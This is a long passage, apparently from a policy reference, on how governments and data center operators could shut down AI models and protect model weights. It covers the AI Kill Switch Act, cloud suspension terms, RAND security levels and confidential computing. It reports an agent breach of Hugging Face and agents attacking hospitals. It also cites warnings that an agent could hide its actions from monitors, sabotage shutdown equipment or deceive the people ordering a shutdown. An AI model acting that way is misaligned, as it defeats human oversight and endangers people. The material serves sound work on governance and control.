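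The largest such event came at 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026, after a fault on a 230-kilovolt line. In *Dominion Load Transfer Event*, Wharton (2026) told the committee that oversees operations at PJM, the regional grid operator, that about 3,800 megawatts of demand had moved to backup power. Power Magazine puts the shift at about 3 percent of PJM's demand at the time. The equipment inside the buildings worked as designed, but PJM recorded spikes in voltage and frequency on the grid, which suggests that abruptly disconnecting many large sites at once could endanger it.

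If a utility cut power to a single data center, the site's generators would probably start. Many sites store enough diesel for a day or more and have contracts for further deliveries. The operator controls the generators and batteries as well as the grid connection, so it can stop machines that the utility can't. This is a strong reason to put a shutdown duty on the operator at step 4 rather than give the government a new power over utilities at step 6.

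American officials use emergency powers over data centers' electricity to protect the supply for everyone else, not to shut down models. In summer 2026 the Department of Energy repeatedly allowed grid operators to switch data centers to their own generators during heat waves, including six times for PJM between May and July, according to Spotlight PA (2026). Combs (2026), in *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*, describes a similar order in October. The data centers keep computing under these orders.

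### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The bill covers the ability, the authority and the duty to shut a model down. A covered company would have to be able to stop a model from answering, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. It would also have to report incidents within 15 days.

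The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, would give the orders after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary could issue an order after a "covered incident", which includes unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. The term also covers some events that might come before any damage, such as a system hiding its actions from monitoring or interfering with a lawful shutdown. Failing to maintain the required abilities could cost a company up to $2 million a day, and defying an emergency order up to $20 million a day.

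A company is covered if it meets three conditions:

1. It operates a covered AI system, or a product that incorporates one.
2. It makes the technology available to others, for example through a hosted service.
3. Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from the technology in the previous year.

A system is covered if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. At November's rent of $7.19 an hour for an Nvidia B300, that buys about 13.9 million chip hours. If each chip can perform about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers and averages 40 percent of that speed, the total is

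13.9 × 10⁶ × 3,600 × 0.4 × 5 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 10²⁶ FLOP.

This is about the same as California's threshold but would rise as rents fell or chips became faster. The model underlying DeepSeek-R1 took about 2.8 million hours on much slower chips. Even at the B300's rent, those hours would cost about $20 million, so the model would fall well short.

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Congressman Ted Lieu's office, describes the kill switch requirement as one for developers. The text itself refers to companies that operate the technology and offer it to others, which may include some hosts. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, Monique Bhargava, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, reads the bill as mainly targeting frontier developers and the companies that first build systems on their models. She doesn't expect it to reach ordinary businesses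 that use those systems.

In case A, where a foreign developer runs its own closed model on rented American chips, the developer would be covered if it earned enough. The department could order it to stop, but might struggle to collect a fine from a company with few assets or customers in the United States. The cloud provider holding the machines probably wouldn't be covered, because its customer operates the model, and a colocation landlord almost certainly wouldn't be. The bill would therefore give the department no clear power over the one company it could easily reach.

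In case B, where an operator serves foreign open weights, the result depends on how the department counts revenue. Amazon operates K3 on Bedrock and sells access to it, so it meets the first two conditions. It may not meet the third if the $500 million refers to revenue from K3 alone, but it probably would if the department counted all the frontier models Amazon sells. K3's training cost would also have to be high enough, and its developer hasn't shown the department what it spent. Even if Amazon were covered, the order would stop only Amazon's copies.

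The bill probably wouldn't cover the agent in the Brown paper's example either. The mid-sized firm running it is unlikely to earn $500 million from it, and the developer doesn't operate it. Case C also usually involves no covered company, because nobody offers a half-trained model to customers.

The department could close some of these gaps when it updates the definitions of covered companies and systems, which the bill requires it to do every year. It must consider the systems' capabilities and how the developer makes the weights available. For instance, it could lower the revenue threshold for services that host dangerous open-weight models. Congress could address the problem more directly by letting the department send an order to whoever controls the machines when the model's operator is unreachable or refuses to comply.

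The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face breach began during such a test, with an unreleased OpenAI model. The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, though Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. The revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI draft would also let the government block dangerous models, but blocking a release doesn't stop a copy that is already running.

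### What contracts already allow

Cloud providers can already cut off a customer under their own contracts, without a new law. As of 2025, Amazon's standard cloud agreement let it suspend a customer immediately on notice if the customer's use posed a security risk to Amazon's service or to any third party, or could harm other customers. The customer still had to pay charges that accrued during the suspension. Google normally gave customers 24 hours to correct a breach of its acceptable-use policy, but it could act at once to protect its service or to comply with the law. Microsoft's subscription terms let it suspend only the minimum necessary part of the service.

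An agent attacking a hospital from rented machines would easily meet Amazon's test. It is less clear whether these clauses would cover a model that had performed alarmingly well on a hacking test but had not yet attacked anything.

Colocation landlords usually negotiate their contracts privately. The terms commonly let the landlord suspend service for unpaid bills, danger to people or the building, and equipment that interferes with other tenants, often after notice and time to fix the problem. These clauses are better suited to an overheating cabinet than to an AI agent using a cabinet's machines to attack a utility in another state. A landlord could add a clause covering serious attacks launched from a tenant's machines. The tenant would also need to put the same clause in its contracts with its own customers, since the landlord has no agreement with them.

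In January 2021 Amazon gave the social network Parler about a day's notice before suspending it over violent posts. Parler sued, arguing that Amazon owed it 30 days' notice, but a federal judge refused to order Amazon to restore the service. Parler was back online with another host about five weeks later, so a suspension by one host may only take a service offline temporarily.

A host can disable some of a customer's services and leave others running. Microsoft did this in September 2025, when it disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's Ministry of Defense after The Guardian reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft said it had relied on its own business records and had not looked at the customer's content. It acted seven weeks after the report, which was enough time for a review but would be far too long if an AI agent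 were operating out of control.

All these clauses allow the operator to suspend service but don't require it to. The operator can refuse a government's request, and it may have a commercial reason to, especially if the customer is one of its largest. Bhargava reports that some companies now ask AI vendors for shutdown terms in their contracts because they can no longer unplug a system that runs on someone else's machines. A host state could also require such terms in its own contracts with operators, but they would protect only the services it buys.

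### A building shared with a hospital

Suppose the 20-megawatt building also houses the servers for a hospital's patient records. If the hospital has its own cabinets, the landlord can switch off the agent's cabinets at their breakers without cutting power to the hospital's. Each cabinet usually has two power feeds, so the landlord has to know which pair of breakers belongs to which tenant.

The case is harder if the hospital's records and the agent both run on the same cloud provider's machines. The landlord can't separate them, but the cloud provider can suspend the agent owner's account without affecting the hospital. An order to the landlord would be a mistake unless the cloud provider was unreachable or the agent had taken over the software the provider uses to control its machines. In either case, the landlord would have to cut off all the provider's cabinets, including those running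 the patient records.

Patients can die when a hospital loses its computers. Hannah Neprash, Claire McGlave and Sayeh Nikpay estimated in *Hacked to Pieces?* (2023) that ransomware attacks on American hospitals killed 42 to 67 patients covered by Medicare, the public insurance for older people, from 2016 to 2021. A planned shutdown should do less harm than an attack, because the hospital can get a warning and switch to a backup site or paper records. Ten minutes' notice might be enough for a hospital that has rehearsed the switch, but one with no second copy of its records may need hours.

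The agent in the Brown paper's example is also inside hospital systems, so officials would have to weigh the danger to one hospital in the building against the danger to many outside it. They can do this sensibly only if the operator can tell them quickly who else would lose service. A landlord that keeps a current list of tenants running hospitals, emergency lines or payment systems could answer in minutes, at least for its direct tenants.

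A hospital may also use the model itself, for example to summarise patients' notes. Shutting down K3 would then interrupt the hospital's work even if every machine in the building stayed on. The AI Kill Switch Act requires the department to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when it writes its rules, and suggests moving users to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. This helps with a managed service, which can often redirect requests to another model, but not with a colocation landlord, which has no requests to redirect.

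### Wrongful shutdowns and liability

RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Without them, officials will sometimes shut down a harmless system or stop far more than they intended. For example, the June 2026 export order against foreign users of two Anthropic models ended up cutting off all users, not just foreign ones. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the order came after the government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

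The harm from a mistaken shutdown depends on what the machines were doing. Developers regularly save copies of a half-trained model, so stopping a training run in case C usually wastes only some computing time. Stopping a service also harms its users. The rent alone on a cluster like the 6,000 GB300 chips that Nscale is to provide to Tencent would be around $1 million a day at B300 prices.

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider an order, but has to obey in the meantime. The department then has five days to decide, and if it doesn't respond, the request is denied. A mistaken shutdown of a cluster that size could therefore cost $5 million to $7 million in rent before the department's deadline. The company may also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. With fines of up to $20 million a day for disobedience, most companies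 would obey the order while they contested it. An emergency requires this, but it makes correcting mistakes quickly more important. The bill also gives appeal rights only to the company that receives the order, so a hospital that lost its records system would have to find another legal route.

An operator that suspends a customer on its own initiative risks claims from that customer and from others whose service it interrupts. The suspension clause protects it fairly well against claims from the suspended customer, as Parler's case suggests. Other customers have typically done nothing wrong, but their contracts often limit them to a partial refund. If a hospital pays $50,000 a month and its contract refunds 30 percent of that for a day's outage, it gets $15,000, however much the outage cost it. Contracts also commonly excuse failures caused by government orders. A patient harmed by the outage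 has no contract with the operator and could still sue it for negligence.

The AI Kill Switch Act does not give immunity to companies that obey an order. Congress has provided such immunity in other laws. Under the Defense Production Act, nobody is liable for damages that result from complying with an order issued under it, even if a court later finds the order invalid. The law that authorizes the Department of Energy's emergency orders gives narrower protection, shielding companies from penalties under environmental law when they must run a generator to comply.

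The broader protection makes more sense for operators, because they can't judge in ten minutes whether an order is valid. It should cover only actions the order requires. An operator that cuts off the wrong tenant because its cabinets are badly labelled should remain liable, or it would have less reason to label them properly. Domestic immunity wouldn't protect the operator if a foreign developer sued in another country.

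If the operator is immune, the hospital or a wrongly suspended customer may be left with the loss. German police law generally compensates people whom the police required to help avert a danger they did not cause. A similar rule for AI shutdowns would move the cost of mistakes to the state, so officials would have a reason to order the narrowest shutdown that works.

### The switch as a target

A system that can turn off any customer in a large cloud within minutes is also useful to criminals and hostile states. Governments have created this kind of problem before. American law requires telephone companies to build wiretapping capability into their networks, and in 2024 investigators found that Chinese hackers had broken into systems used for those wiretaps.

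An attacker might also forge an order. In 2021 Apple and Meta gave customer data to hackers who had sent fake emergency requests while posing as police. A forged shutdown order could take a competitor or a hospital offline, so the operator should call the authority back on a number it already has on file, and two employees should approve any shutdown that affects more than one customer. These checks might take ten minutes.

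Colgan and colleagues warn that a capable agent might also interfere with a shutdown by compromising the equipment that would carry out the order, or by persuading or deceiving the people who would give it. An operator can guard against this by having a technician open the breakers by hand as the last step. This is slower, but the agent can't block it by taking over the control software.

Developers are moving towards faster, automatic shutdown methods. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". It also notes that strong AI systems run across many machines, so unplugging one machine would not stop them. Automation suits a developer that can read its agents' reasoning and stop a single agent, but it would be dangerous for a data center operator that has only a power meter.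 The simple five-minute meter check that raises three false alarms a day would shut the building down each time if it were wired to the breakers.

### What a workable duty would contain

The least burdensome requirement is a contact whom the authorities can reach at any hour and who can act without waiting for the company's lawyers. The EU has had a similar requirement for companies that host public content since June 2022. They must maintain a contact point for orders to remove terrorist material, and must remove the material within an hour of receiving an order. The authority normally has to explain the procedure to a company at least 12 hours before sending it a first order.

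The operator should also be able to isolate one customer without stopping the others. A managed model service would need to be able to stop a model or block one account. A cloud provider would need to be able to switch off one customer's machines and freeze its credentials. Both should preserve the storage as evidence. A landlord would need to be able to cut one tenant's power feeds, including those from batteries and generators, and unplug its network links, but would not have to find a particular model. If the tenant is a cloud provider, the authority should contact that company first and turn to the landlord only if nobody responds within, say, half an hour.

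An operator won't know whether its shutdown procedure works until it tests it. It could rehearse once a year on spare machines or a volunteer tenant's cabinet, measure how long isolation took, and check that neighbouring tenants noticed nothing. Rehearsals should include nights and weekends, when fewer staff are on site. Hospitals and other critical tenants could use the same rehearsals to test switching to a backup.

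The law should name a single authority that can order a shutdown, since an operator contacted by the police, a cyber agency and an energy regulator may waste time working out whom to obey. Each order should identify the customer or machines, state the reason, and expire after perhaps 72 hours unless a court extends it. The AI Kill Switch Act sets no expiry date for orders. Fairly weak evidence, such as connection logs and a credible report from a victim, could justify a short, narrow shutdown, but disconnecting a whole building should require much stronger evidence. The suspended customer and any tenant that loses service should both be able to appeal, but the order should stay in force during the appeal.

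Most of these measures would add little to what a large operator already does to prepare for fires, floods and cyberattacks. Small hosts can also run frontier models, so exempting them entirely would leave a gap, but they don't need the same programme. A company with ten chips in one rented cabinet could meet its duty with a phone that someone always answers and a correctly labelled breaker.

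## Protecting model weights

Shutting down a model stops only the copies on the operator's machines. Someone who has already stolen the weights can run another copy on private chips, without the operator's customer checks, logs or filters, and can cheaply remove the model's trained refusals. The developer can't withdraw the stolen copy either.

Stealing a model is also far cheaper than training one. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites an estimate that the computing power used to train GPT-4 cost $78 million, while running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which someone irreversibly leaked one of the most capable models of its time.

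A duty to protect weights fits case A best, because a foreign developer's closed weights stay on the operator's machines for as long as the service runs. It also fits case C, because the copies a developer saves during training are portable versions of the model (Foundation for American Innovation, *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, 2026).

In case B, the duty to protect weights serves no purpose because the public can already download them, and RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of such a model. An operator serving Kimi K3 should still make sure that nobody swaps the files for a tampered version, but comparing the files' cryptographic hashes with those of the originals is enough for that.

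Some operators hold closed weights themselves. As of 2025, Amazon ran Anthropic's Claude models on Bedrock in accounts that Anthropic could not access, including in European data centers. These operators need nearly all the protections that a developer needs.

The theft of a model's weights also does less harm as the model ages. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, the best of which tend to be open-weight. Stolen weights might therefore give a criminal gang a head start of about a year. That is long enough to do serious damage, but a legal duty to protect the weights could reasonably end once an equally capable open model is available.

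### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing a password to a military takeover of the building. It defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each based on the attackers it should withstand. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Some measures it adds |
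|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard, a programme against insider threats |
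| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Confidential computing, limits on outgoing data built into hardware, four independent layers of security |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weight storage on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

RAND's experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels but disagreed sharply about the highest. Some believed that SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others believed that nothing would seriously hinder a top state operation. RAND itself concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible".

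Limiting outgoing bandwidth in hardware is one of the more promising measures, because model weights are so large that a slow connection greatly delays theft. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* calls weights uniquely defensible because nobody can memorise terabytes of numbers or pass them on in conversation. A thief could copy a closed model the size of K3 (2.8 terabytes) in about six hours over a connection of one gigabit per second. If hardware limited the outgoing connection to one megabit per second, copying would take about 260 days.

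The slower connection can still carry answers, since text takes up very little space. At four bytes per token, it carries about 30,000 tokens a second, enough for roughly 600 people receiving 50 each. A service with 60,000 simultaneous users would need a connection a hundred times faster, and a thief who took over all of it could copy the weights in under three days. The measure therefore works much better for a research cluster than for a popular chatbot, which helps explain why RAND's experts argued about it.

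The same approach doesn't protect know-how. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal a better training method. An operator can do little to prevent this, because most of this knowledge is in the developer's offices and its employees' heads.

### Where developers and operators stand

In *Security*, an undated talk on data centers and model weights, the leader of the SL5 Task Force estimated that most frontier developers were finishing RAND's SL2 benchmark and moving to SL3. The task force is a non-profit project with participants from AI companies, government and data centers. The estimate is the speaker's own, since developers don't publish such ratings, and it may be too high for some of them. The speaker also said that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their own laptops, which would fail SL2.

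In May 2025 Anthropic announced stronger security for its most capable models, including limits on outgoing data. The measures were meant to stop criminals and other non-state attackers, but not the most capable states. Eighteen months later the company decided that this kind of progress was too slow. It has delayed training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, partly to improve the security of its weights, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay.

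The Task Force published a first draft of its own standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026), in March 2026. The standard is meant to enable developers to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. The draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, and assumes an attack comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

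Less is known about operators. The Foundation for American Innovation compared widely used security standards with the needs of a data center that trains frontier models. It found that the standards work well for ordinary computing but were not designed for AI training. For example, they commonly rely on security staff being able to inspect traffic as it crosses a network, but the links between AI chips have no points where staff can do this. Operators therefore either treat an AI cluster as an ordinary data center or improvise.

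### Dividing the work

RAND's measures are for developers. Thiergart and colleagues also write mainly for the organisation that owns the model, and expect it to pass requirements on to its suppliers. The division in this table is therefore an inference from what each company controls in case A, where the operator rents out its own chips.

| Task | Developer | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Building | States the security level it needs and inspects the site | Provides walls, guards, alarms and shielding |
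| Staff vetting | Vets employees who can use the weights | Vets guards, technicians and contractors |
| Hardware supply | Tells chipmakers early which security features it needs | Buys, inspects and tracks the equipment |
| Network separation | Keeps unapproved software off machines that hold weights | Isolates those machines and limits outgoing data |
| Encryption | Encrypts the weights and keeps the keys | Supplies chips that can protect weights in use |
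| Access rights | Decides who may use the weights, with two people approving sensitive actions | Removes its own administrators' access and logs every entry to the room |

A colocation landlord has less to do because the tenant brings the servers, but the building matters more. Under the SL5 draft, rooms that hold weights need continuous walls, floors and ceilings, no ordinary windows, and double-door entrances that stop an intruder from following an employee in. Cabinets must weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, or ten-billion-fold in power, because a spy can reconstruct data from the signals that electronics give off. A landlord can't offer this in a hall used by dozens of tenants, so it would have to rent out a separate building or build a sealed room inside one.

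At least two people with the highest clearance must be present in these rooms at all times and escort everyone else, including repair technicians. The most trusted employees would be vetted again every 13 months. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is good enough against the best-resourced states and think governments may have to help. Government help is complicated at a foreign site because the developer's government may not trust the host state's checks, and the host state may not let a foreign government investigate its citizens.

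Operators also control non-AI equipment that can give an attacker a way in. Each server usually contains a small extra computer that lets technicians restart the server or reinstall its software remotely. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, an attacker who takes over the management network connecting these computers could compromise a whole cluster. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026) recommends tracing where power, cooling and control equipment was designed, built and programmed, and who services it. In October 2026, attackers took over refrigeration controllers at hundreds of French supermarkets, forcing the stores to throw away stock. A similar attack on a data center could overheat the chips.

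### How confidential computing works

Encryption normally protects weights on a disk or a cable, but a chip has to decrypt them to calculate with them. At that moment, an administrator who controls the machine could copy them. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by keeping the decrypted weights inside a part of the hardware that the machine's owner can't read. With the developer's own model on rented chips, it works roughly as follows:

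1. The chipmaker builds a secret key into each chip and signs a certificate for it.
2. When the chip starts, it calculates fingerprints of its software and settings.
3. The developer's key server, which can be in another country, sends the chip a random number.
4. The chip signs the number and the fingerprints with its secret key. This signed report is called an attestation, and the random number stops anyone from reusing an old one.
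5. The key server checks the signature against the chipmaker's certificate and the fingerprints against a list the developer has approved.
6. If both match, the server sends the key for the weights through an encrypted channel that ends inside the protected hardware.
7. The chip decrypts the weights there and runs the model. Prompts arrive encrypted, and answers leave encrypted.

If an administrator installs altered software to copy the weights, the software's fingerprints change and the developer's server withholds the decryption key. When everything works, the operator stores only encrypted weights and can't read prompts or answers. It still knows how many chips the developer uses, how much power they draw and how much data goes in and out.

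The slowdown from confidential computing is not a serious obstacle, at least on one chip. In 2024, Jianwei Zhu and colleagues at Phala, a company that sells confidential computing, measured a slowdown of less than 7 percent for typical language model queries on an Nvidia H100. Experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among measures for AI security and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth.

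Confidential computing doesn't stop attackers who steal a developer's keys or bribe its staff, and a flaw in the approved software could expose the weights. Thiergart and colleagues also warn that an attacker might combine individually permitted operations to leak the weights. Confidential computing also can't guarantee that a service keeps running, because the operator can always switch the machines off.

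Physical access is the most awkward gap for a foreign site. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the server's main processor for part of their protection, and that chipmakers' security promises exclude physical attacks. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix used equipment costing less than $1,000 to tap servers' memory connections and extract keys from Intel and AMD processors. The keys let them forge attestations, including for a system whose Nvidia chip had its protection turned off. An operator has all the physical access such an attack needs. Confidential computing on current hardware therefore protects well against remote hackers and curious administrators, but much less well against a host determined to steal the weights.

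### Conflicts with inspection and logging

Confidential computing makes some other duties in this reference harder to carry out. An operator can't check which model is running or keep prompts and answers if the hardware is designed to hide them. If the police ask it to preserve storage after an attack, it can hand over only encrypted files, and cutting the power erases the chips' memory. In confidential computing mode, Nvidia's H100 also turns off detailed performance counters that could help distinguish training from serving.

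A facility power meter would still work, but the SL5 draft includes power conditioning that stops outsiders from using the power line to learn about the computing inside. The same equipment could smooth out the regular pattern in power use that reveals a training run. A regulator that wants both SL5 security and power monitoring would need a meter inside the protected area, guarded as closely as the chips.

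Attestation can reduce the conflict. Suppose a host state requires models above a certain level of ability to be evaluated before they run there. The developer could use software that checks the fingerprint of the weights before loading them and keeps the required logs, and the chip could attest that this software is running. The operator would then know that the model is approved without seeing its weights. Someone the state trusts would first have to read the software, because attestation proves only which program is running, not that it does what the developer promises.

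Infrastructure clouds lose little, since they normally can't look at customers' data. A managed model service that reads prompts to filter them would have to run its filter inside the protected hardware or leave filtering to the developer.

### When the host state wants the weights

RAND mostly assumes that the attacker is a foreign state acting secretly. It warns that weights will be much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for operations at home. Such a state can send agents to work as guards, place its own equipment on the network or take over the building. It may also get a court to order the operator to decrypt the weights, but an operator that doesn't hold the keys can't comply.

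The Gulf campuses are the most prominent example of this problem. In May 2025 President Trump announced agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to build large AI data centers. The chairman of G42, which is building the Emirati campus, was also the UAE's national security adviser at the time. G42 is therefore poorly placed to keep OpenAI's weights from the Emirati state, though this is not evidence that the state wants to steal them.

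The security conditions published for the campuses are general and concern chips more than weights. When the Emirati campus was announced, the Department of Commerce said that American companies would operate the data centers, and the UAE agreed to align its security rules with American ones to prevent the diversion of technology. In November 2025 the department approved up to 35,000 GB300 chips or their equivalent for G42 and the same for Humain, a Saudi state-backed company. Both had to meet strict security and reporting requirements, which the announcement did not specify. Inspectors can detect missing chips by counting them, but they cannot detect copied weights this way.

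When Microsoft invested in the Emirati AI company G42 in 2024, it considered how to protect model weights. Its president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that one option was a "vault within a vault", a separate part of the data center with its own restrictions on physical access. This would help protect the weights from G42's ordinary staff. Whether it would also protect them from the Emirati government depends on who guards the separate area and what the guards would do if soldiers arrived.

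Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) identifies risks beyond theft. Local law may let a government compel a company to disclose data or change how it operates. Once a developer depends on a foreign data center, the host state also gains leverage in unrelated disputes. The buildings are also vulnerable to attack. Iranian drone strikes damaged three Amazon data centers in the Gulf region in March 2026, and no agreement with a host state can rule out another attack.

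There are good arguments for building in the Gulf anyway. Brookings mentions cheap energy, permissive siting rules and Gulf investors' money, while some American states and counties are restricting new data centers. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that the speed of getting power matters more to a project's returns than energy prices or taxes, but this is a weaker argument for the Gulf because, according to Brookings, the United States already connects data centers faster than most countries. The Trump administration also argued that Gulf states would turn to Chinese suppliers if the United States refused them.

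Brookings therefore asks which workloads belong in which countries, and under what conditions. It plans to publish a framework for answering this, but a rough answer is already possible. Training and unreleased models need the strongest protection and don't have to be close to users, so they are the least suitable for a risky location. An older model near the end of its commercial life is much more suitable, because a thief would gain less from it and hosting it nearby gives local customers faster responses.

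For sensitive uses, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a site that only serves finished models, with one-way data links and fixed software. RAND believes developers could build one with proven technology. But because its connectivity is limited, the site would suit an emergency service or a defence ministry better than a public chatbot.

### The export control on weights

In January 2025, the Biden administration created a control on sending closed model weights abroad as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. The control remained in American regulations for nearly two years, but nobody enforced it. According to Faegre Drinker, it was classified as 4E091 and covered closed-weight models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, while exempting open weights. Developers would have needed a licence to send the covered weights abroad, with exceptions for companies from close allies.

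BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* also extended the control to some weights that had never been in the United States, depending on the technology used by the foreign facilities that produced them. In case C, a foreign developer that trained a large closed model on American chips in Malaysia might have needed an American licence to transfer the weights to its home country.

Under new guidance, American cloud providers were to watch for warning signs when they trained an advanced model for the American subsidiary of a foreign company and then handed over the weights. The subsidiary could otherwise have rented chips in Virginia, trained the model there and sent the weights to a parent company that couldn't buy the chips.

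Companies were due to start complying with the rule on 15 May 2025, according to GAO, the auditing agency of the U.S. Congress. Two days earlier, the Department of Commerce announced that it planned to rescind the rule. It did not formally do so for another eighteen months, and Pillsbury, a law firm, wrote that companies had to judge the risk of not complying for themselves. Morrison Foerster, another law firm, reports that the November 2026 export rule, which restricts remote access to chips, removed the classification for model weights.

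No American export control now applies specifically to closed model weights. They appear to fall into the catch-all category of export law, which requires a licence mainly for embargoed countries, blacklisted companies and prohibited uses such as weapons development. OpenAI could therefore probably send weights to Abu Dhabi without a licence for the weights themselves. The Commerce Department can still restrict particular models by order, as it did with two Anthropic models in June 2026.

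Chip licences give the department a more regular form of control. Morrison Foerster note that the November rule restored licence requirements for advanced chips going to several groups of countries, one of which includes the UAE and Saudi Arabia. The department can make a licence conditional on guards, vetted staff and inspections, which would also protect any weights on those chips. These conditions have the advantage of placing the duty on the company that controls the building. But they work only for American chips, and only while the operator needs more of them or fears losing its licence.

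### Contract, certification or law

The weights may be a developer's most valuable property, so it has a strong commercial reason to demand good security in its contract with an operator. The contract can specify who holds keys, who may enter a room and how quickly the operator must report a break-in. WilmerHale recommends settling such duties before buying equipment, and the SL5 draft would extend them to subcontractors.

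Relying on contracts alone to protect model weights has three weaknesses. A developer will pay to prevent its own losses but has less reason to pay to prevent harm to strangers, such as a hospital that someone attacks with a stolen model. A small developer may also have little bargaining power with a large cloud provider. Finally, a contract can provide compensation after a theft, but it can't recover copied weights.

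Certification would let a developer compare operators and spare each operator a separate inspection by every customer. The Foundation for American Innovation suggests adding AI-specific requirements to a US government standard, NIST SP 800-53, and the SL5 draft takes the same approach. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked auditing methods seventh in importance. That paper discloses that several of its authors work for Irregular, which sells security audits and could profit from the recommendation. The case for audits is still sound, because a developer can't verify from abroad whether an operator's guards follow the rules.

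A law makes most sense as a minimum standard for protecting closed models that could do serious harm if stolen. The EU's AI Act places the duty to protect such models on the provider alone. A host state could give data center operators a matching duty, beginning when the developer notifies them that they will store the weights, so that operators aren't responsible for protecting weights they don't know they hold. The law could set the required level of security, a certificate could serve as evidence of compliance, and the contract could divide the work between developer and operator.

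SL3 would be a reasonable minimum today, since its measures already exist and address threats from criminals and disloyal employees. Requiring SL5 in 2026 would effectively ban hosting these models. A legislature could set a later date for SL4 to give operators time to replace chips and rebuild rooms.

The cost of the highest security levels is uncertain because no frontier developer is known to have built an SL5 data center, but delay alone could be expensive. The Carnegie Endowment estimates that starting a year late would cost a typical 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million over its life, or over 5 percent of its value. At that rate, three extra months for shielding and inspections would cost about $125 million, not including the shielding itself or the guards.

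Daily work would also become harder. Under the SL5 draft, engineers couldn't write and run code freely on machines with access to weights. They would have to physically carry large amounts of data between sites on encrypted disks, which Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge might make it infeasible to train one model across several locations. In RAND's interviews, measures that slow down staff were among the most controversial.

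Gekker and colleagues argue that governments should help pay for security that a company can't justify commercially. Some of RAND's researchers wrote an essay for IFP, a Washington think tank, proposing a national American effort to reach SL5. Which government should pay is less clear when the model is foreign. The developer's state has the most to lose from a theft but may not want to share secret intelligence with an operator abroad. The host state can vet guards and protect the site, but its taxpayers would be paying to protect a foreign company's property, possibly from their own government's spies.

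## When several states claim authority over the same operator

Nscale's deal with Tencent involves a British operator, a Chinese customer and machines in Indonesia. The chips are American, so the US government can also set conditions on their use. Each of the four governments may have good reasons to give Nscale orders, but nobody checks beforehand that the orders are compatible.

### Territory and nationality

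International law recognises several grounds on which a state may claim authority. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* applies two of them to data centers, following a standard American reference work on foreign relations law. Under the territorial principle, a state can regulate what happens within its borders and conduct elsewhere that has substantial effects there. Under the nationality principle, it can regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they act. Indonesia can therefore claim authority over the machines within its borders, and Britain can claim authority over Nscale, a British company. If an AI agent on those machines attacked a utility in Texas, the United States would also have a territorial claim.

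Large cloud companies often run foreign sites through local subsidiaries. Germany can treat a German subsidiary of Amazon as a German company, but the United States can still order the American parent to use its control over the subsidiary.

A state can also reach foreign companies through their contracts. In 2024, the U.S. Department of Commerce proposed a customer-check rule that would have required an American cloud provider to drop a foreign reseller that failed to fix a problem with its own customer checks within 30 days, as the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin explains. A reseller in Jakarta would have had to follow American rules to keep its contract, even though no American official could fine it.

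A state may make rules for its companies' conduct abroad, but it generally can't send police into another country to enforce them. The United States can fine Amazon in Seattle for what it does in Frankfurt. Germany can send officers to the data center in Frankfurt but can't arrest the engineers in Seattle who run the software. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* concludes that a state's control depends on its enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing international agreements.

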